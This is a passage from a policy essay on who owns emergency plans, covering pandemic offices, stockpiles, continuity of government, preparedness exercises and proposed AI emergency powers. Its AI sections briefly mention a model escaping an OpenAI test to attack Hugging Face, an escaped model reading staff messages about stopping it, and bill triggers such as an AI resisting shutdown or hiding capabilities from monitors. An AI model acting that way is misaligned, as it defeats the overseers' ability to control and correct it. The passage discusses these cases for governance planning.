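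Tim Morrison, who ran the merged directorate for a year, calls the change a consolidation in *No, the White House didn't 'dissolve' its pandemic response office* (2020). The directorate combined three teams whose work overlapped, covering arms control, terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, and global health and biodefense. The NSC staff had grown to nearly 400, which people in both parties thought was too many. Morrison's staff went on to draft a national biodefense strategy and coordinate American help against Ebola in the Congo.

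The two sides agree on most of the facts. A USA Today fact check, summarized in KFF's *USA TODAY Fact Checks Claim Trump Fired ‘Entire’ NSC Global Health Unit*, found that Bolton had disbanded the unit and that nobody replaced its head, Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer. But some staff moved to other NSC teams, so the popular claim that Trump had fired all of them was partly false. CNN (2020) reported that the official with the most similar job had less authority than Ziemer.

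So the merged team could still write plans, but it had lost some of its access to leaders. This is the main criticism in *Lessons Ignored*, a Just Security article by Jeremy Konyndyk, who ran the US aid agency's response to Ebola under Obama. Capable specialists remained, but they were scattered among teams with other priorities, and few could get a warning to senior leaders.

The 2018 strategy put the health secretary, Alex Azar, in charge of coordinating the other departments. Bernard doubted that a defense secretary would return a health secretary's calls. In February 2020, according to Task & Purpose, a military news site, GAO auditors found that agencies were reluctant to commit resources to the shared effort because nobody had settled how to make joint decisions. GAO's finding is better evidence than either side's articles, because GAO had no stake in the quarrel and reported before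 the worst of the pandemic.

None of this shows how much the merger affected the response to COVID-19. Cameron thinks it clearly slowed the response but concedes that nobody can assess the full effect. It is also unclear from Roll Call's reporting whether a dedicated team would have got its warnings through to the cabinet, and warnings from any source require a president who is willing to listen.

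The 2014 Ebola response shows more clearly what goes wrong when ownership is scattered. Obama's White House had split the subject among several teams in 2009, and according to Konyndyk, none of them could see the whole problem. In October 2014 Obama put Ron Klain in charge. A week later, gaps in federal policy on screening travellers still led several governors to impose their own quarantines on returning medical workers. Klain's team got the agencies to agree on a single policy, which sent travellers from the affected countries through five airports and had local health departments monitor them for 21 days. Konyndyk was defending a structure that came out of this episode, and the quarantines show that putting one person in charge did not end the confusion immediately.

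### Three hours in January 2017

Obama's officials had one formal occasion to pass on what they had learned. A 2016 law required them to hold emergency exercises with their successors, and the two teams met on 13 January 2017, a week before the inauguration. The White House's *Readout of the Principal-Level Transition Exercise* (2017) lists 30 people from the incoming side, including most of the future cabinet, and calls the session productive.

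Politico's *Before Trump’s inauguration, a warning* (2020) gives a less favorable account, based on the documents and interviews with more than a dozen people who attended. The session lasted about three hours and covered a hurricane, a cyber incident, a terrorist attack and a new influenza virus, H9N2, that was overwhelming hospitals in Asia. Officials warned that ventilators and antiviral drugs could run short. Some of the newcomers had barely spoken to the people they were replacing.

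Many of the complaints came from Obama's former aides, who in March 2020 had a motive to blame their successors. They said they had left detailed memos that nobody seemed to have read. But a former senior Trump official confirmed the distrust of Obama's people, telling Politico that bringing them up meant "an immediate rejection". Even if the office, the staff and the document all survive, a plan can lose its owner when new leaders refuse to read it because of who wrote it.

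By March 2020, about two-thirds of the Trump representatives from that room had left the administration. If they left at a steady rate, about 30% of those remaining left each year, and half were gone after two years. A planner who briefs leaders only when the government changes should expect half of them to be gone by the middle of a four-year term. Briefing each new appointee on arrival avoids this problem and takes about an hour per person.

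The outgoing side's list included Anthony Fauci, who already directed the federal institute for infectious diseases. He was not a political appointee who had to leave, so he was still in that post when COVID-19 arrived.

### An office that existed only in law

After COVID-19, Congress tried to stop the cycle of openings and closures with a December 2022 law that requires the White House to have an Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. Its first director, the retired general Paul Friedrichs, started in August 2023 (AABB, 2023). The office had 15 employees at its peak in 2024, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. A former leader of the office, writing in Think Global Health, puts the team at more than 20.

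In April 2024, Trump told Time magazine that he would probably disband the pandemic office if he won, according to Axios' *Report urges sustained U.S. biodefense buildup* (2024). His administration inherited six of the office's staff in January 2025, and all six had left by the end of June, although the law was still in force. Gerald Parker, a veterinarian and biosecurity specialist, led a small NSC team on the same subject until he resigned in July. Even the press had trouble working out who owned the subject. Several news outlets had described Parker as the pandemic office's director, but the office's former leader says Parker never held that post.

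The administration had a case for consolidating. Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) points out that a separate office had divided pandemic work from the rest of biodefense, which the NSC already handled. It argues that a reorganization alone should not be read as a sign of declining preparedness. That is fair, and it applies to 2018 as well. But people still have to carry on the work after a consolidation. The White House had as many as 30 people on biological security at the end of Biden's term and afterwards, at times, had nobody working solely on it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026). The Atlantic Council thinks the cuts went too far.

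One consequence that directly concerns AI is the delay of a revised policy to make companies screen the buyers of genetic material that could go into a biological weapon. Biden's officials issued the original in 2024, and Trump ordered a revision by August 2025. A year after that deadline, it had not appeared. A White House official told The Washington Post that the old policy was inadequate and that the administration was strengthening it. Staff turnover may also have contributed. A former official told NOTUS that another set of biosafety rules was late because the people working on it kept changing.

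In July 2026, seven weeks after WHO declared an emergency over Ebola, the White House put Sara Brenner in charge of the pandemic office, on loan from the health department and with no staff. It also brought Rachel Idowu, an experienced epidemiologist, back to the National Security Council (NSC). The office's old playbook had gone to the NSC in 2025, and American Oversight (2026), a watchdog group, began requesting records to find out which plans the government was using. On 30 November the health secretary named Brenner acting head of the Food and Drug Administration, according to ABC News' *What to know about acting FDA Commissioner Dr. Sara Brenner* (2026). That job would leave her little time to run the pandemic office.

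### Britain's missing committee

In Britain, ownership lapsed more quietly. A subcommittee of Britain's National Security Council was supposed to oversee threats, hazards, resilience and contingencies, so it was where ministers would have asked whether the pandemic plan was any good. It had stopped meeting before 2020. Hallett also heard how officials moved from pandemic work to planning for a British exit from the European Union without a deal. Nobody had decided that pandemics no longer mattered, but the exit had a fixed date, so it took priority.

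Some witnesses saw a benefit in the diversion, because the no-deal work trained crisis staff and taught the health department a lot about its medicine supplies. That training and knowledge were useful in 2020, but the strategy was still the one from 2011.

In July 2024 the prime minister created a replacement, a single ministerial committee on resilience under a senior cabinet minister. In April 2025, Hallett told that minister that several improvements, including the new committee, had "not fundamentally altered" the central system (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Letter from the Chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster*, 2025). By June the government had marked her recommendation on simpler structures as closed, according to UK Government (2025). A committee is also a fragile owner, because its members can let it lapse by not scheduling the next meeting. Publishing its meeting dates would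 at least let outsiders notice if it stopped meeting.

### Who owns an AI plan?

The institutions that might own an AI plan are only a few years old and have already been through a change of administration. President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up to test advanced models, outlasted the order, and in June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name probably helped it survive, because leaders who distrust a predecessor's work can more easily keep an office they have made their own.

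Turnover is a problem for companies too. OpenAI's preparedness team assesses whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm. In July 2024, OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Madry, to other work. It was advertising for a new head of preparedness in December 2025 and hired someone from Anthropic for the post early in 2026. No evidence links these changes to the escape in July, and other staff kept working on the subject throughout.

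If each head stays only 18 months and the company takes 6 months to find the next, the post is vacant a quarter of the time. A deputy with full authority to act, whose own post is vacant just as often but at unrelated times, would reduce the time with nobody in charge to about 6%. Having a deputy doesn't help if a reorganization removes both people at the same time.

The Future Society, a nonprofit, notes that no US federal plan governs what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, published in November 2025 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes an owner for such a plan. It recommends making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks across the government, with enough money to do the job. A separate working group, led jointly by the NSC and the White House science office, would coordinate the agencies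 and report regularly to Congress. CNAS also wants officials to prepare contingency plans so they can act faster.

The proposal covers technical knowledge and money well, but access to leaders less well. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and a commerce secretary who needs the Pentagon's help in an emergency could have the same trouble that Bernard foresaw for a health secretary. The working group could make up for that, but it would have two chairs. If they and CAISI's staff each assume that someone else is keeping the plan current, the plan has no owner. One of the three should be assigned that job in writing.

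Australia's crisis framework gives each kind of hazard a lead minister and a coordinating department, but AI isn't on the list. The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) warns that officials would probably fall back on the arrangements for cyber incidents, which the framework defines as events that affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. That definition would not cover a chatbot that coaches someone in making a biological weapon. The article proposes adding AI incidents to the framework and writing a dedicated plan, as China partly did when it listed AI security in its national emergency plan of February 2025. The new category would achieve little until someone names a lead minister, which the article does not do.

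### Making ownership last

The obvious remedy is a law, though the pandemic office shows that creating an office by law doesn't keep it staffed. Because Congress had created the office, the White House could put someone in charge in July 2026 without setting anything up, but nothing had happened automatically when the staff fell to zero a year earlier. A law for an AI office could name an official to take over whenever the post of owner is vacant, and require the government to tell the legislature of the vacancy within 30 days. A determined president could still ignore these requirements, but would have to do so deliberately.

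Career staff preserve knowledge of a plan when leaders change. Cameron stayed at the White House until March 2017 and briefed the new national security adviser and homeland security adviser in person. That handover worked for a while, and the directorate ran for another year under Ziemer. Then Bolton became the third national security adviser in about fifteen months and closed it. Career officials can explain why a plan exists, but they cannot make a new boss value it, and their managers can move them to the next crisis. At least one person who knows the plan should be exempt from reassignment.

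Mandatory handover exercises help more when new leaders don't know the plan than when they distrust it. If they distrust it, it may work better to let them revise it and reissue it under their own names within, say, their first six months. Some will make the plan worse, but they will have read it and will find it harder to dismiss as their opponents' work.

An outside auditor can tell the public that a plan no longer has an owner, which the government has little reason to announce. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that Hallett wanted a new statutory body for civil emergencies. Auditors usually have no power to fill a post, though, and GAO's warning of February 2020 came far too late to act on. A short check every year would work better. The auditor telephones the person named in the plan to confirm that someone still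 holds the job, then asks when they last updated the plan, whom they have briefed since the last election or change of chief executive, how much money they control, and how long it would take them to get the leader on the phone that night.

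## Keeping the people, powers and supplies the plan needs

An official may have an up-to-date plan and still be unable to carry it out. Carrying out a plan takes trained people, legal powers, supplies and working telephones, all of which deteriorate when they go unused.

### What Cold War planners kept ready

Starting in the 1950s, the United States spent heavily on continuity of government, the arrangements that keep a lawful government working if it loses its leaders or capital. Planners imagined a nuclear attack on Washington and worked out what the survivors would need.

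| Item | Example | What could make it useless |
|---|---|---|
| Relocation sites | Raven Rock in Pennsylvania for the military, Mount Weather in Virginia for civilian agencies, and a bunker under the Greenbrier hotel in West Virginia for Congress | The enemy learns where it is |
| Lines of succession | A 1947 law that puts the Speaker of the House after the vice president, then the Senate's president pro tempore and the cabinet | Everyone on the list is in one building |
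| Standby administrators | Private citizens whom President Eisenhower appointed by letter in 1958 to run emergency agencies, such as Frank Stanton of the broadcaster CBS for communications | The person retires or dies |
| Emergency orders | Presidential emergency action documents, drafts that need little more than a signature | The law changes |
| Protected communications | An Air Force command plane, one of which was always in the air from 1961 to 1990 | Other offices change their equipment |

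The Greenbrier bunker shows that these risks are separate. For about thirty years, government employees posing as the hotel's television repairmen kept it supplied and in working order. The Washington Post revealed its existence in 1992. The bunker was still in good repair, but the government gave it up because its protection had depended on secrecy.

### September 11, 2001

Shortly before 10 a.m. on September 11, the White House asked the Pentagon to put continuity measures into effect, according to the 9/11 Commission. Vice President Dick Cheney was already in the shelter under the White House. Helicopters took congressional leaders to Mount Weather, and the deputy defense secretary went to Raven Rock. President George W. Bush, who had been in Florida, flew to air bases in Louisiana and Nebraska before returning to Washington that evening. The planes and bunkers worked, and nobody had to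 use the line of succession.

The telephones worked less well. Bush told the commission that his line to the White House shelter kept cutting out and that for a time he could not reach the defense secretary. The Pentagon ran a conference call on the hijackings, but its operators struggled to add the Federal Aviation Administration, which was tracking the planes, because they had equipment problems and trouble finding secure phone numbers. An agency representative joined at 10:17, fourteen minutes after the last hijacked plane had crashed. That person had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to the agency's decision-makers.

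Bush then kept a rotating group of roughly 100 officials at two bunkers for months. The Washington Post reported in March 2002 that the officials had found too few phone lines and computers several generations old, which could not connect to current government databases. The tunnels were still there after the Cold War, but the cheaper equipment inside them, which needed replacing every few years, was out of date.

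The attacks also exposed a gap that Congress still hasn't closed. Governors in most states can fill empty Senate seats, but only an election can fill a House seat. The House needs a majority of its members to do business, and by its own practice it counts only the living. If an attack killed 400 of the 435 members, 18 of the 35 survivors would be enough for the House to pass bills, but if an attack killed nobody and left 220 members in hospital, the House could not act.

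In 2004 the House voted 353 to 63 against a constitutional amendment to allow temporary replacements for its members. The next year, Congress required states to hold special elections within 49 days if more than 100 House seats fall vacant, and the House adopted a rule that lets it work with fewer members if it can't gather a majority after several days. Some scholars doubt that the rule is constitutional. A commission of former officials and scholars asked for an amendment again in 2022, without success.

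### America's missing masks

The Strategic National Stockpile, the US government's reserve of medical supplies, sent out about 85 million N95 respirators (the American counterpart of FFP2 masks) during the 2009 pandemic. When COVID-19 arrived, it held about 12 million, and about 5 million more that had expired. The health department estimated that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion in a year, a rate at which 12 million would last about 30 hours.

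The United States mostly ran short of money and had other priorities, whereas the French state had changed its mind about who should pay. Congress tightened the stockpile's budget after 2010, and the stockpile's managers concentrated on products with hardly any other buyers, such as smallpox vaccine and anthrax drugs. Hospitals could order masks from ordinary suppliers. Relying on those suppliers was reasonable in a normal year, but many of them were in China, and in early 2020 countries around the world all ordered masks at once.

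Replacing all 85 million masks would have provided only about nine days of supply. After that, hospitals would have had to rely on factories for masks, and nobody had arranged for enough of them to be ready.

The ventilators had a different problem. In 2020 officials disclosed that 2,109 of the stockpile's ventilators were unavailable because a maintenance contract had lapsed the previous summer. An inventory count would not have revealed this, since none were missing.

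### Three entries for every item

Supplies expire, but people and agreements also go out of date, usually without anyone noticing. Suppose a plan lists one contact at each of five cloud companies, and a fifth of people in those roles change jobs each year. After three years, each entry has a 51% chance of being right, and the chance that all five are right is under 4%. If someone calls every number once a quarter and corrects the list, the chance that all five are right never falls below about 76%.

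An owner can catch most of this decay by recording each item's quantity, expiry date and last test result. There were too few American masks, and the ventilators failed testing. It is best to treat an expiry date as the date to test an item. Federal researchers checked nearly 4,000 stored N95 masks, many past their expiry dates, and found that about 98% still filtered well enough. But most of France's old surgical masks failed their tests.

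For an AI plan, the record might look like this.

| Item | Quantity to record | Out of date when | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | People on each shift who can read a company's logs and examine its newest model | Someone leaves, or a company releases a model they have never used | Call them on a Sunday and count who is working within an hour |
| Legal power to compel a halt | The companies and systems it covers | The law or the technology changes | Lawyers draft an order against a named system and look for grounds to challenge it |
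| Access to computing providers | The share of rented AI chips whose owners have a named contact and know what proof to expect | A contact moves, or a new provider opens | Ring at night and ask the provider to freeze a dummy account |
| Communications | Lines that do not run through the systems under suspicion | Numbers, equipment or encryption keys change | Hold a whole meeting on those lines |
| Essential services without AI | Hospitals, power companies and others that can work for a week without their AI supplier | An organization drops its manual procedure | Switch the AI off in one office for a morning |

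Staff are probably the scarcest resource. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed framework under which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate new models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a company could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline, so the requirement would work only to the extent that CAISI had enough people and tools to keep up. Suppose five companies each release a model every two months, and an evaluation takes one team four weeks. CAISI would need to do 30 evaluations a year, and one team can do 13. With two teams, at least four models a year would still be released without an evaluation.

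The government also needs people who can recognize an emergency when someone reports one. In a scenario by Wasil and colleagues, worried employees at an AI company want to warn the government but don't know whom to contact. Wasil and colleagues recommend a hotline staffed by people trained in AI and national security, along with auditors stationed inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. A country with few specialists could borrow some. Chatham House suggests rapid-response teams drawn from allied countries' AI safety institutes, which already test models together.

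The communications row in the table matters more for AI than it did for the bunkers, because an escaped model that has got into a company's network may be able to read the messages in which staff discuss how to stop it. A printed phone list and a few telephones on another network cost almost nothing.

### Treaties in the drawer

Some of the things a plan needs are documents. Chatham House argues for drafting agreements before a crisis, and its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, in which countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. A US-led draft had been ready for years by the time governments supported the idea, so they could agree on a text relatively quickly.

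Chatham House sets three conditions for such a draft to be useful:

- Its core must be settled. Governments have to agree in advance on the scope, the main obligations, the wording and, in general terms, how to handle compliance.
- Its details must be adjustable, both to fit the crisis and to allow amendments later.
- Those who carry it out must be ready to use existing enforcement bodies, alone or alongside new ones.

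Kigali is an encouraging example but not a close one. Its purpose was to slow global warming, not to protect the ozone layer as Chatham House describes, since HFCs do little harm to ozone. Countries had been discussing proposals since 2009, so they had seven years to get used to the idea, and no sudden crisis brought the agreement about. AI also has no treaty like the Montreal Protocol, which Kigali amended and which already met the third condition with its own fund, expert panels and trade rules.

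The first condition is the hardest for AI, because governments disagree about the scope and main obligations. Chatham House suggests that diplomats draft a text in quiet times, without anyone promising to sign it, and leave enforcement and cost-sharing for later. That would save weeks of work on wording, but the issues left for later are the ones most likely to delay signing in a crisis.

Smaller documents may be a better start because they need fewer signatures. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. Two governments could draft a joint request to cloud companies, or the message they would send to tell a rival power that a training run has stopped. A lawyer would need to reread these documents every year or so, as with the presidential drafts.

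### A halt by letter

The US government has already forced an AI company to withdraw two models, without a law written for the purpose. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

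The letter's main advantage was speed. The department most likely relied on export controls, which let it tell a company privately that it needs a licence, effective immediately. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, and never before to control access to a model. But export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software that stays on American servers. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the letter also required a licence for the models themselves rather than for particular dangerous outputs, which makes the legal argument harder. The order was also broad enough to lock out some of the researchers who might have fixed the problem.

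Anthropic complied at once, so nobody knows what would have happened if it had refused. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5*. Planners should treat this power as having worked once, when the company cooperated, and note that its legal basis is doubtful.

### The bills before Congress

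Several proposals, none of which is law, would replace such improvisation with a power meant for AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* covers three more proposals from one week in November. One is a revision of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on oversight of the most advanced models. The emergency power in the original version applies only to a "catastrophic risk", according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

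| Proposal | When the government could act | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | After a listed incident has occurred | In a House committee in late November |
| FRONTIER Act | At a risk of more than about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or about $1 billion in damage | Introduced in July; summary of a revision published on 19 November |
| SAFE AI Act | At a "serious and immediate danger" | Outline published on 19 November |
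| Senate draft | When a model is unsafe | Under negotiation in September |
| Anthropic's draft | When a federal court agrees that a catastrophe is imminent | Leaked in October; Anthropic is revising part of it |
| California's recommendations | In an "emergency" | The governor-elect plans to start work in January |

The first of these, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, has the most detailed machinery. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the ability to cut off users and shut their systems down. The homeland security secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after any of four kinds of incident:

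- an AI system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it hides a capability, an intention or an action from those monitoring it
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage.

Only the last of these requires harm, which is an improvement on California's current law. The secretary would have to update the list of covered companies and systems every year. A yearly expiry date is sensible because the bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. If the cost of building an equally capable system halved every year, one that costs $120 million today would cost $30 million in two years, and the bill would no longer cover it.

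The bill would not have covered the emergency that drew attention to it, the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. It counts only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only companies that offer the system to others. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, the attack began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. A lawyer might reply that a test stops being structured once the model has broken out of it, but the fact that the model was unreleased would still be a problem.

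The date on the text may explain this. It is 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the sponsors had drafted the text in advance, as Chatham House recommends. That let them act within two days, but the text still had the gap about tests.

The rest of the inventory also has gaps. An order would go to the company whose system caused the incident, so it might not cover a cloud provider that is unknowingly hosting escaped copies. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, which is no shorter than California's usual deadline. The fine for defying an order would be up to $20 million a day. That would hurt a company that earns $500 million a year from its system (about $1.4 million a day), the minimum for coverage, but one that earns $20 billion a year (about $55 million a day) could afford to pay. The secretary would also have to consider making companies move users to a backup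 or an earlier version of the system, which would help only if that version doesn't have the same fault.

### Who should be able to stop whom?

Emergency powers are prone to abuse, which is harder to correct when the powers are secret. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, has traced the early presidential emergency action documents through declassified records. Some provided for censorship and for detaining people the government considered dangerous. The current versions are classified, and Congress does not routinely see them. Public powers can also outlast their purpose. Presidents have kept renewing the national emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979.

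The June letter illustrates the objection. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable 5's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Outsiders could not tell who was right because the government published neither the order nor its reasons. The government had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that some people suspected it was singling the company out again.

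Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would require the Commerce Department to petition a federal court in order to suspend a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The department would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

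The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. It would also have to weigh the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone. That is slightly unfair, since the court would reach this step only after finding a grave danger. But a judge could find the danger proven and still refuse the order because of the harm it would do. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft "doesn’t include everything" the company wants in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*), and he promised to revise the wording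 on state laws.

Whether the government should go to court before acting depends on what it is trying to stop. If a company plans to release a model next month, a judge can hear both sides first, and waiting does no harm as long as the company can't release the model in the meantime. The draft applies the same test to a model that is already copying itself, which could be out of reach before lawyers finish a petition.

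Under the Kill Switch Act, review would come after the order. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime, and it could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The secretary would have to report each order to Congress and check that the company had carried it out. These safeguards have weaknesses. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before issuing an order, but all three serve the same president. Orders would have no end date, the report to Congress would have no deadline, and a company's request would count as refused if the secretary didn't respond within five days.

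Courts have restrained the government in this field, but slowly. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026), a law firm newsletter, reported in September that a court had struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic about half a year after it began. A company forced to keep its main product offline for that long might not recover.

American wiretap law offers a compromise. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorize surveillance of a suspected foreign agent immediately but must apply to a court within seven days. An AI halt could work the same way. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after, say, 72 hours unless a judge extended it after weighing the harm on both sides. At $55 million a day, a mistaken order would still cost the larger company in the earlier example about $165 million in revenue, but the time limit would restrict the damage an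 official could do out of spite.

Refusing to create a standing power would not remove the danger of abuse, because in June the government found a power to use without a published standard or a set procedure. Rozenshtein concludes that Congress should supply both. Still, a clear power would be easier to use than a legally doubtful one, and officials might use it more often. Chatham House wants emergency powers tied to triggers set in advance, with judicial limits and strict transparency. The government can publish the triggers, the office that gives the order and the date an order lapses, because none of these would help an attacker. The contact lists and the technical methods for cutting off a system can stay secret, provided that a few members of Congress from both parties, and an auditor who reports to those members, have access.

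## Exercising the plan and acting on what the exercise shows

An auditor can phone a contact to check that they still answer, but it takes an exercise to find out whether the contacts, legal orders and engineers work together fast enough. The cheapest kind is a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an invented emergency in a room. In a command post exercise, they work at their usual desks and send each other real messages while the organizers supply news of the invented emergency.

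Suppose the couple with the garden wedding spend an evening walking through the move to the hall. They may find that the cousin and the best man each thought the other had the key, that the caterers need five hours instead of four, and that the hall has no licence to serve alcohol. An exercise can reveal confused roles, unrealistic timing and missing powers. It won't show how the couple will behave when eighty guests are wet and a mother refuses to leave the garden. It also won't show what happens if the registrar breaks a leg, unless somebody thinks to include that.

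### Two rehearsals for influenza

Britain and the United States each held a large pandemic exercise in the years before COVID-19. Britain's was meant to test systems "to the extreme", according to the UK Government's *About Exercise Cygnus* (2020). HHS, the US federal health department, reported on the American one in its *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020).

| | Exercise Cygnus (UK) | Crimson Contagion (US) |
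|---|---|---|
| Dates | 18–20 October 2016 | 13–16 August 2019 |
| Invented virus | An influenza that infects up to half the population and causes 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths | An H7N9 bird flu from China, forecast to make 110 million Americans ill and kill 586,000 |
| Starting point | Week 7 of the response | 47 days after the first American case |
| Participants | More than 950 people, from 13 government departments, the health services, 8 local emergency forums and 6 prisons | 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and many local health departments |
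| Report | July 2017 | January 2020 |

The UK government's report on Cygnus concluded that the command structures were sound but that plans, policies and capacity could not cope with a severe pandemic. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that social care could take them. Some plans referred to organizations that no longer existed. Some organizations had no written plan and relied on staff who remembered the 2009 pandemic, many of whom were leaving. Participants discussed mass burials and rationing hospital care without evidence of how the public would react.

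Crimson Contagion showed that the US health department, which was supposed to lead the response, could not assign tasks to other departments or pay them for help. Nobody was sure whether the main disaster law, which unlocks federal relief money, covered a pandemic. The department estimated that it would need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccine and other supplies, and that American factories could not make enough masks, needles or syringes.

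It also exposed smaller faults that would have been hard to spot in a written plan. The health department and the federal disaster agency, FEMA, both sent briefings to the White House, so officials there did not know which was authoritative. States received no acknowledgement of their requests for supplies, so they sent them again, and the duplicates clogged the system. Many state press officers missed their conference calls because no federal agency had their contact details.

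Both exercises began about seven weeks into the response, after the virus had been detected and leaders had decided to act. In the American scenario, the health secretary had already declared an emergency and WHO had declared a pandemic. So neither exercise tested the trigger or the activation, although late activation is one of the most common ways for a plan to fail. Cygnus's organizers also fixed the times of the ministers' meetings in advance, so the exercise could not show how long ministers would take to meet.

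The format also made the participants look better prepared than they were. Most of the eight local forums that took part had revised and practised their plans in the months before Cygnus, which they could not do before a real pandemic. Health officials managed to advise all eight, but in a real pandemic they would have had to advise all 42 forums and attend about five times as many meetings.

### What became of the findings

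The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), tracks the 22 lessons from Cygnus up to the start of COVID-19. In Scotland, 14 were complete by then. The 8 unfinished ones included fitting protective equipment to the staff who would wear it, expanding social care and updating the 2011 strategy.

In England, officials had drafted an emergency bill and done some of the work on managing excess deaths, but they had not finished the plans for a surge of patients in hospitals and social care, or the review of the strategy. The board in charge of the work did not meet for a year from November 2018, and the programme was two years behind schedule. The delay also held up Wales, which apparently decided to wait until London had updated the strategy.

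Some of the follow-up did happen. Cygnus had left out family doctors and other primary care, but a later exercise, Pica, covered them in September 2018, according to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). The emergency bill also helped, because ministers could adapt it quickly in 2020.

The government told Parliament in October 2020 that it had accepted all 22 recommendations and "acted on each" of them (Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (2020) reproduces the statement). This doesn't strictly contradict the inquiry, since starting work on a recommendation counts as acting on it. The wording of the recommendations made such claims easy, because an official can complete a recommendation to consider something just by thinking about it. Much of the Cygnus report advises that "consideration should be given" to something, and several of the American recommendations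 also ask the health department to "consider" a step.

The American follow-up is harder to judge. HuffPost, relaying The New York Times, reported that the Trump administration took little action on many of the lessons. But the final report was dated January 2020, the month the United States confirmed its first COVID-19 case. Even a diligent department could have carried out very few of the recommendations by then, though it could have fixed the list of press officers between August and January. Only Congress could have provided the $10 billion.

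Follow-up was the main failure in both countries, but better follow-up would not have been enough in Britain. Cygnus was not designed to find ways to stop a virus from spreading, so completing all of its 22 recommendations would still have left the country without mass contact tracing. A smaller 2016 exercise, Alice, dealt with the coronavirus MERS and did bring up quarantine. Its report never reached local government, whose national association did not learn of the exercise until 2022. The health department had also begun to study quarantine in East Asia but paused the work while it rearranged its priorities.

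### Plans that mainly reassure

Matt Hancock heard about Cygnus and the board when he became health secretary, and told the inquiry he had been "reassured that essentially everything was in hand". In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke calls plans that reassure people without being workable "fantasy documents". Clarke examines plans for cleaning up huge oil spills, evacuating the area around a nuclear power plant and recovering from nuclear war.

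An organization that wants to do something dangerous has to persuade regulators and the public that it can control the danger. If nobody has ever controlled such an event, the organization has no record to point to, so it offers a plan instead. Clarke doesn't argue that the planners were simply lying. Before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, the oil companies had a plan for a 200,000-barrel spill that called for equipment to reach the scene in about five hours. The equipment barge took about 14 hours because crews had unloaded it for repairs.

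Cases like these suggest how to recognize a fantasy document:

- It gives exact figures for things that nobody has done, such as the five hours.
- It treats an unfamiliar disaster as a larger version of a familiar one. Civil defence planners compared nuclear war to natural disasters, for instance.
- Its main readers are regulators or voters, and the people who would carry it out have not read it or lack the equipment.
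- It doesn't mention any conditions under which it would fail.

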